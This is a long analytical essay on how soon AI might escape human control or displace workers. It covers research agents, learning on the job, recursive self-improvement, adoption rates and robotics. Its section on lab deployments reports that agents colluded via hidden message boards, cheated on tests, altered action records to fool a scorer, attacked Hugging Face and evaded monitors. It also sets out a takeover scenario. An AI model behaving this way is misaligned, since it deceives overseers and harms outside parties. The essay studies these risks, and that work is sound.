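Even so, they rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It tried the first, got some positive results, and stopped exploring after 5 hours. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and dismissed them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors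 who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The two agents revised their papers through fifteen rounds of review by a helper agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents needed to start again with a better experiment, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They had time to start again, and they finished with more than half of the money for running the model unspent. They could also have given a new helper agent the question without the history of failed attempts.

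Of the seven capacities, the agents were good at representation and at carrying out a plan. They were poor at expectation, because they misjudged how much a small failed experiment should count against an idea and how much another day's work might be worth. They were also poor at checking whether the plan was still a good one, which is part of self-monitoring. Kirgis and colleagues say the main problems were a lack of judgement and of creative problem-solving, although some of the team think the agents simply became locked into an early belief.

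When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same faults appeared. That agent did find a realistic dataset, but it had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

This is a small study with several limitations. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way to answer the question. They did not score their own papers on the same scale, so the human baseline is a general standard of what deserves publication. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them toward a negative result. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. But the gap was wide, two different models failed in similar ways, and METR's evaluations in November also found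 models weak at work requiring judgement. The test is good evidence that, in mid-2026, agents were much better at the engineering of research than at deciding what research to do.

It is weaker evidence about how soon AI could speed up AI research, because much of that research may consist of improving a known score, which agents are good at.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that such capable models have not replaced more office workers because they don't learn on the job. New employees are often of little use for months, and become valuable by learning how the firm works, studying their own failures and picking up small improvements. A language model can't learn this way because using it leaves its weights unchanged.

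Its user can write better instructions, but Patel thinks this is a poor substitute. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student try to play, sending her away at her first mistake, and writing down what went wrong for the next student, who has never held a saxophone either. No notes would be good enough to make this work.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly complained on Patel's podcast in 2025 that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. He thought it would take about a decade to fix this and the other weaknesses of current agents. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do. Both accept that models will keep getting better at what they can already do, but they claim that an important ability is missing and that nobody yet knows how to add it.

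An agent may not need to learn as people do if something else works well enough, such as a context long enough to hold its whole history. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of finding particular passages in texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Those texts are more than seventeen times as long as the memory of the agents in the first Vending-Bench. But the question in such a test specifies what to look for, whereas Luna had to detect that there was something to look for. Opus 4.8 gradually stopped following instructions that it had acknowledged at the start of its research.

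Written notes are another candidate, and the evidence on them is mixed. In Vending-Bench 2, the best balance doubled between Gemini 3 and Opus 5, although no model's weights changed during the simulated year. Agents can evidently keep a business running for a long time without learning in Patel's sense, but this doesn't show that they get better at it. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group, in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could write down what they had learned. They had not improved after 30 attempts, which closely fits Patel's saxophone example.

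The third possibility is further training. A developer can collect one model's failures and train the next model to avoid them. This happens every few months and benefits every copy at once, which no human profession can match. A model could also learn to do better research by practising against a reviewer that spots bad work, like the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' test. Both papers in that test were bad, however, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Training also works best for problems that many workplaces share, and less well for local details, such as the fact that one customer always pays late.

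These substitutes probably work well enough for jobs in which somebody can write the lesson down and the agent can tell when it applies. Claudius became a better shopkeeper because people turned its mistakes into a procedure. For full economic displacement, AI systems would have to write such procedures themselves. They would also need some other way to acquire tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have never written down. Chip engineers, for example, have a lot of this knowledge. For physical replacement, AI systems would have to do both with no people left to learn from, although by then they might be training their own successors.

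An agent that depends on notes would find it harder to cause active loss of control, because it can't easily pursue a secret plan for months without writing some of it down where its overseers could read it. If the agent could learn by changing its weights, it would no longer face this obstacle, because people can't yet read a plan in a network's weights with any confidence.

Patel's argument is a reason to expect delay, but the transition afterwards may not be gradual. He points out that copies of a model that could learn on the job would work in many jobs at once and could pool what they learned. If he is right, the years in which agents seem unable to hold down a job could end quite suddenly.

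## AI agents in use at laboratories and firms

AI companies already run thousands of agents, though agents may not yet be ready to do a person's job, and some have done work that nobody assigned. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to message one another, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. They used the messages to cheat on the test together, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

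### The Hugging Face incident

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after spending six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

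According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, published under the same title, the episode began when one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board. Within hours, more than 50 others were posting there, and the group had found a general way to work out the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had plainly cheated, so they spent several days researching how to fool it rather than simply submit the answers. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. Agents most often said they joined to learn how the scorer worked, though some wanted solutions to particular tasks, or computers and passwords that the group could share.

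Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few agents that had broken out separately. She found large teams, with projects that continued after the agents that started them had finished. Some agents ended their own runs early, at the risk of failing their tasks, so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, according to the LessWrong version of the investigators' report.

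In Chai and Railton's terms, these agents showed a lot of planning and learning. They also kept going much longer than the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which gave up on promising ideas within hours. One reason may be that most of the cheating came from an unreleased model that the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model". Another may be that an agent can quickly test whether a trick works, but needs judgement to tell whether a research idea is good.

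The investigators found no aim that reached beyond the test. The agents tried to alter records of their actions, but they did so to mislead the scoring program and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were also willing to end their own runs, which shows that they were not protecting themselves individually. This fits Bostrom's remark that software agents may not care about any particular copy. None of this makes the behaviour safe, because people also read the records that the agents tried to alter. But active loss of control would require agents to keep opposing people over a long period, and these agents opposed a scoring program for about a week.

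The agents also depended completely on OpenAI for upkeep. When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. People could still take back control once they knew what was happening, but they found out late. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. For about two months, agents had some freedom from human oversight but no ability to keep their own computers running.

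The investigation covered only one week of activity, and OpenAI's terms excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked.

### From small deployments to robust ones

A few months earlier, METR had studied whether agents inside AI companies could start and sustain a rogue deployment without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for a highly robust one.

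A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. This matters because today's most advanced models have to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so an AI in the same position would have had to leave such notes. The safeguard would weaken if developers built models that could do long reasoning without writing it down.

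The companies took part voluntarily. Each could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and each could remove private information about itself. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. If any of this biased the report, it probably made the report milder.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident don't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them itself. Still, Cotra thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to maintain a rogue deployment. She wrote in August that agents would probably be able to do so within six months. In her scenario, the hidden agents would recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, staff would hand over more and more of the company's work, until the agents controlled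 how it developed its next models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too.

This scenario requires very little physical independence, because people would keep building data centres and paying for electricity, thinking the company was doing well. It does require agents that can stay hidden from people looking for them, and METR found current agents weak at stealth and at anticipating an adversary. Cotra writes that, measured against the cheating known six months before, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. That is hard to assess, because the agents cooperated extensively but didn't have to survive a determined attempt to stop them, which may be harder.

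### How much AI research AI does

Companies already hand some of their research to AI agents. Anthropic measures this on a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls AI "leading", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured had reached AL5.

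Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal messages and documents. It acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work carries risk and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own employees. These evaluators may be able to check the ratings.

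Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster or that a quarter of the researchers are unnecessary. Suppose AI did a share *f* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. The whole would then go faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

With *f* at 26%, the factor is only 1.35. At 90% it would be 10, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last part. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has encountered an example, with human reviewers becoming the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

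People are also handing over much of the supervision of AI agents to automated systems. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, but people saw only about 50 of the most urgent cases. The low number of blocked decisions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects misbehavior. In either case, Anthropic's staff now rely on automated systems to identify which agents need their attention. Passive loss of control would require this kind of delegation, although the staff can still reverse it.

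According to OpenAI's figures, agents do a lot of the work in its research organisation but set little of its direction. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, it had used less agent time than human time. These figures count all the time an agent runs, even if it achieves nothing. Attendance has fallen at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them because agents are so good at this kind of troubleshooting. But very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and people still decide which results to pursue.

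OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The success rate for such tasks therefore overstates how often agents can complete them alone.

OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. It would need the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing in their agents, which the intern also lacks. There is some evidence of progress. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, somebody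 had already picked out the points where a decision was needed, and noticing those points is harder than choosing well at them.

Companies have a stake in these numbers, and some of their evidence is weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it can do all of the work.

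### Why the loop matters to short timelines

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and can speed it up further. Much of the case for expecting self-sufficient AI within ten years depends on this loop. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that AI agents left to do research alone today would probably get stuck, and that progress would stop within weeks. But she expects adequacy in AI research within about two years and parity perhaps two years after that. At parity, companies would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she thinks supremacy would follow within another year.

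Cotra expects the AI systems this process produces to learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need. They could then learn to control robots, mine ore and make chips, and the remaining work would mostly be building and deploying enough machines. Someone who doubts that the loop will be strong can still expect AI to improve, but would have to estimate when it could replace humans in physical work from the much slower progress of robots.

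Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a better AI model may not be better at the part of research that is holding up progress, and that more research may not produce a better AI model. Even when each improvement helps with the next, the improvements may get smaller. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which runaway improvement begins when the gain from AI's help exceeds the rate at which the remaining problems get harder, not when AI reaches any particular level of intelligence.

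### How strong the loop would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the conditions under which AI progress would keep speeding up even if AI companies hired no more people and bought no more chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Researchers can raise that score by improving *algorithmic efficiency*. If efficiency triples, a company needs only a third of the computing power to train an equally good model.

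Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities together. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

where a unit of efficiency is an increase by a factor of about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is about 6.5, based on how models' scores rise with the computing power used to train them. The middle quantity therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

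To raise a model's score by one point without more chips, researchers must improve efficiency by about 15%. But they find the easiest improvements first, so with a return of 1, keeping up the same pace afterwards takes about 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher makes research more than 15% more productive, it more than covers this extra effort, and progress accelerates. If it adds less, progress slows unless the company provides more people or chips.

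Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by about 9% for each point that a model's score increases. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

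The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and the estimates the researchers list vary a lot. Using each estimate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, moves the threshold as follows.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
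| 10-fold | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would make the loop self-sustaining only on the highest estimate, and 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their improvement, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be about 2% to 4% per point over 16 points. Research also needs more than engineers' labour. The claim that the loop is already self-sustaining therefore depends on both the highest estimate and the 9% gain.

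It is harder to say how long this will remain true. An average over 16 points hides any recent change, and the latest points may have added much more than the first. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone.

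Other limits could weaken the loop. Ideas about how to train a model have to be tested on chips, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other work besides final training runs. A million artificial researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If software already gets half of a chip's possible performance, improving it can at most double that performance. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect that AI may produce spurts of progress that end when a part it can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

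They also think that AI could improve much faster at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making algorithms faster, without getting much better at most other work. This acceleration would be real and would show up on benchmarks, but it would not lead directly to the broadly skilled systems that Cotra expects to run mines and factories. It might lead to them indirectly if a narrow system discovered, for example, how to make models learn efficiently while people are using them, which Patel considers the main missing ability. I.J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought one would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines. On this analysis, it might not follow even if machines did all of the research.

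### How long firms take to use AI

Even a very capable AI system displaces no one until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that any general-purpose technology takes decades to come into wide use, and that AI probably will too. Researchers first develop a new capability. Companies then have to turn it into a product reliable enough for a particular job. Customers have to adopt the product and then reorganise their work around it, and most of the benefit usually comes at this last step.

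Their best example is electricity. When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, they gained little, because the old building was arranged around a single source of power. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned factories around the production line. They also had to learn by trial and error how to hire, train and manage workers differently, and a better motor would not have made these changes much faster.

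Figures on AI adoption so far fit this account fairly well. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that pace, six percentage points a year, 90% of firms would be using AI after about eleven years. New technologies usually spread faster in the middle than at the beginning, and an S-shaped curve through the same two points gives about nine years. Two points are too few for a forecast, but adoption rose slowly during those eight months while agents improved enormously. The survey also counts firms that use AI without changing how they work.

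In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI would have to do practically all work everywhere to displace humans fully from the economy, and its use is very uneven between countries. In September 2025, Anthropic found that people in Singapore used its Claude assistant 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's working-age population, while people in Nigeria used it only 0.2 times as much as expected for theirs.

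Software is the clearest exception. The share of GitHub projects that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic (2026), and people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because programmers have a combination of advantages found in few other jobs: they already work on computers, they can test the results before anyone relies on them, and they don't have to rebuild an office to use a new tool.

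A more serious objection is that firms might no longer need to reorganise themselves to use AI. A firm doesn't redesign its building when it hires an accountant, because the accountant adapts to the firm. An AI that could learn on the job, as Patel describes, might also adapt, which would make the electric motor a poor comparison. Today's adoption figures can't settle this, because they come from systems that don't learn this way. New firms built around AI could also take business from older firms that haven't reorganised, though the new firms would still need customers, premises and licences.

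Slow adoption would also do little to prevent active loss of control. If hidden agents took over an AI company from the inside, as in Cotra's scenario, the extent of AI use in the rest of the economy would make no difference at first.

### Whether the AI industry is an exception

Cotra responds to the argument about slow diffusion by saying that AI could become self-sufficient before the whole economy adopts it. In a note to her post on Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable enough. The industry is lightly regulated, and its companies are keen on new technology and already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier were slow to adopt AI, an AI company could take over the supplier's work. She also expects earlier systems to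 have automated much of the industry by then, so companies could quickly replace them with better ones.

She seems to be right about research. The share of Anthropic's work done at AL4 rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, while adoption among American firms rose by four percentage points in eight months. The two figures measure different things, but that alone doesn't explain so large a gap.

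Her reply is less convincing about the rest of the supply chain, which includes power plants, mines and buildings as well as laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Buying a supplier would not remove this obstacle. AI companies also depend on customers outside the industry, because investors who pay for chips today expect other firms to pay for AI later. If those firms adopt it slowly, AI companies will eventually have less money for the next generation of models. This hasn't been much of a constraint so far, since AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year.

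Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits how fast developers can improve a technology, as well as how fast people adopt it. A program can play millions of chess games against itself overnight, but a self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, where its developers can't let it crash to find out what happens. Robots that maintain a power station or a chip factory would face similar limits. If future systems learn from far less data, as Cotra expects, this argument will be much weaker. The two sides therefore disagree about how much experience of the physical world a very capable AI would still need, and they can't find out from office surveys or coding statistics.

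## Robots, self-driving vehicles and chip factories

Six years before he debated Cotra, Lee went to George Mason University in Virginia to see delivery robots made by the company Starship, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and Lee wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company was far bigger, but its robots were still uncommon.

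Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that engineers had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch earned too little to pay for all this. He doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough. He expects AI to need people for decades, and much of his argument relies on examples like this. They are relevant to physical replacement and full economic displacement, but much less so to active loss of control, which could happen without robots.

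### The last one per cent of driving

Lee's other example is Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving taxis. He recalls that about ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to when it would handle 99.99%. That date turned out to be very hard to predict.

Suppose a taxi ride includes 100 situations that a driver could get wrong. A car that handles 99% of them correctly completes only 37% of its rides without a mistake. To complete 99% of its rides without one, it has to handle 99.99% of situations correctly, which means engineers have to remove 99 of every 100 mistakes. The hardest mistakes to remove come from situations too rare for the software to have learned much from them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of factory robot, wrote in 2019 that good performance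 in the average case does not include the edge cases, and that the edge cases were delaying deployment.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks recounts hearing a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich, and riding in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a licence to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny number compared with the city's other cars. Brooks thinks the technologies that reshaped the world economy each took more than fifty years of large-scale use to do so.

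People also still help the cars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks lists three groups who do this at Waymo: staff who answer passengers' calls, staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Brooks also counts at least three people for every delivery by a food delivery robot: one to load the food, one to take it out and one to stand by at a remote desk. This count is a little harsh because it includes the customer, who takes the food out.

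This history is a better guide to economic displacement than to physical replacement. A robotaxi company has to satisfy regulators and avoid killing pedestrians. Machines in a world without people would have neither constraint, so they could operate with a crash rate that would shut Waymo down. But they would still have to keep mines and power stations running, and if a truck got stuck on one trip in a hundred, another machine would have to free it.

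Counting the forty years since Munich also overstates the delay, because the learning methods that made computer vision work arrived only around 2012. Waymo has still taken fourteen years to get from the car Brooks rode in 2012 to a few thousand taxis in its best-known city. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He doesn't think anyone has that prototype yet.

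### Hands and touch

Companies already sell *humanoid* robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places designed for people. Lee thinks they lack good hands and endurance. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Human hands have a great many touch sensors and can move very precisely. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut.

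*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) gives the fullest argument about hands. It describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, and she takes four times as long because she fails several times to pick up a match and then fumbles to turn it the right way round.

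A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Figure and Tesla, which both make humanoid robots, planned to train them largely on videos of people using their hands. These videos show how hands move but not what they feel, and Brooks doesn't think more videos would help. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and pictures partly because engineers had spent a century working out how to record and transmit sounds and images in a form people could still understand. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. He also thinks that people follow a plan when they use their hands and adjust it by feel, so a robot that learns only to react to what it senses at each moment may be learning the wrong thing.

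Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, and he has predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had called the gap between humanoids and useful work a "few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia sells chips for robots, and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has potential investors who keep asking him why it isn't building humanoids.

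The match experiment supports Brooks less than it seems to, because the woman did eventually light the match with numb fingertips. A poor sense of touch may therefore make a robot slow and clumsy at many jobs without making them impossible. A machine that took four times as long as a worker to light each match, but ran for 24 hours a day instead of 8, would light three quarters as many. However, the woman could still feel with the rest of her fingers and sense the force in her muscles, which most robots can't do nearly as well.

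### The shortage of training data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and asks when. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large model of text and images. Robots need video matched with the commands that moved a robot's motors, and the internet doesn't contain this data. People usually collect it by steering a robot by remote control through a task, such as folding a towel, over and over. In August 2025, the largest published collection of this kind held about one year of data.

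Simulations and online video are cheaper sources of training data, but both have serious faults. Simulations work well for robots that fly or walk. They work less well for handling objects, which depends on friction and tiny changes of shape, and where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people working with their hands, but researchers can't yet recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images.

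Goldberg points out, with some irony, that at the current rate it would take 100,000 years to collect enough data. The rate has already changed. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), published eleven months later, announces a robot model trained on more than 100,000 hours, or over eleven years, of recorded real-world movement. If collections kept growing elevenfold every year, they would reach 100,000 years' worth of data in about four more years.

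I wouldn't count on that, because growth from a small base is easy and every hour of data takes an hour of a machine's or a person's time to collect.

To gather 100,000 years of data in one year, companies would need 100,000 robots working nonstop on tasks varied enough to be worth recording.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs first and letting them collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that have sorted more than 100 million packages, or roughly 500 an hour per machine. Each machine drops a few packages an hour, a success rate above 99%, and human operators still have to help.

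### Brains or bodies

Cotra leans toward thinking that poor software limits robots more than poor hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Cars could already steer and brake, but they lacked software that could drive them. If she is right, one advance in software could make many existing machines useful.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) defends this view in more detail. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines can do much more when a person controls them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used remotely controlled machines to build structures under the sea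 and perform surgery.

Binder also thinks robots could do a lot of work with simple grippers. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and robot hands are already better than that. A robot also wouldn't have to hold a drill made for human fingers, because engineers could mount the drill on its arm.

These examples show that a machine without human hands can do much skilled work, but not that it can do nearly all of it, as displacement would require. Binder says remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. One reason is that the operator had to be paid either way, but the machines may also have been slower than a person on site. A farmer with a hook is also an imperfect comparison, because he can feel the load through the rest of his arm and ask a neighbour to do up a small button.

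Lee accepts part of this argument. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

### What robots could do in 2026

Two 2026 papers relevant to this dispute tested different kinds of robot software. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduces a model that the company trained specifically to control robots, using camera images and an instruction to produce movements. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control robot arms without training it on the tasks. At each step, Astra received pictures and the arm's position, and replied with a distance to move, an angle to turn and how far to close the gripper. A controller carried out the command and returned new pictures, so Astra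 could correct its errors.

The results for π0.7 are the company's own, as reported by The Decoder and BusinessGhana.

| Model | Task and conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Folding T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data | 80% |
| π0.7 | Using an air fryer, first instructions | 5% |
| π0.7 | The same, after half an hour spent improving the instructions | 95% |
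| GPT-6 Astra | RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | RoboDojo, another benchmark | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | LIBERO-GeoMotion: simple instructions, but exact positions and combined turning and moving | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Real robot arms, with no demonstrations | 40% |

The T-shirt result is the most informative for separating the limits of the model from those of the hardware. Physical Intelligence says that experienced human operators did about as well as the model when they first tried to fold shirts with those arms. People know how to fold a shirt, so the remaining failures can't all come from the model's lack of intelligence. The arms or the remote controls must account for some of them, although the operators would probably have improved with practice.

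Astra's failures support Cotra and Binder more directly. It understood its tasks well and could reliably pick things up and put them down, but it chose unsafe grips, attempted movements that the arm couldn't make and misaligned objects. These are mostly faults of control. Astra was also slow, because it had to reason between movements. Its failures show that other kinds of intelligence don't automatically bring good control. Astra is among the most capable general models, but it is much better at knowing where an object should go than at getting it there. Binder may still be right that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

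The same 40% is fairly encouraging with regard to Goldberg's argument, because it shows that a model that learned mostly from other kinds of data could do some physical tasks on the first attempt. Robots may therefore need much less than 100,000 years of their own data. Zhou and colleagues also found that Astra could learn simple techniques from a few demonstrations placed in its context.

None of these rates is close to what an unattended machine would need. π0.7 also can't yet carry out a long job from one instruction. According to one of its developers, it can't make toast when simply told to; someone has to walk it through the steps. Physical Intelligence's post about its earlier π0.6 model describes rising success rates at customers' sites and mentions "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". Like Waymo's cars and Ambi's sorting machines, these robots do commercial work with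 people on call to intervene.

### How fast factories could make robots

Even if software improved enough for robots to do most manual work, someone would still have to build the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. This rise probably doesn't show that yet, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, and few of the robots can do much useful work. Output of robotic arms, which do plenty of useful work, takes about eight years to double.

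Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how a surge in demand might affect production. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by between 1.4 and 2.2. But even with massive government funding, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing.

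New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

The scarcest parts would be precision reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. If robot makers bought the entire world supply of the two scarcest types, they would have enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. This estimate assumes fairly simple hands. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, so solving Brooks's problem could make the reducer shortage worse.

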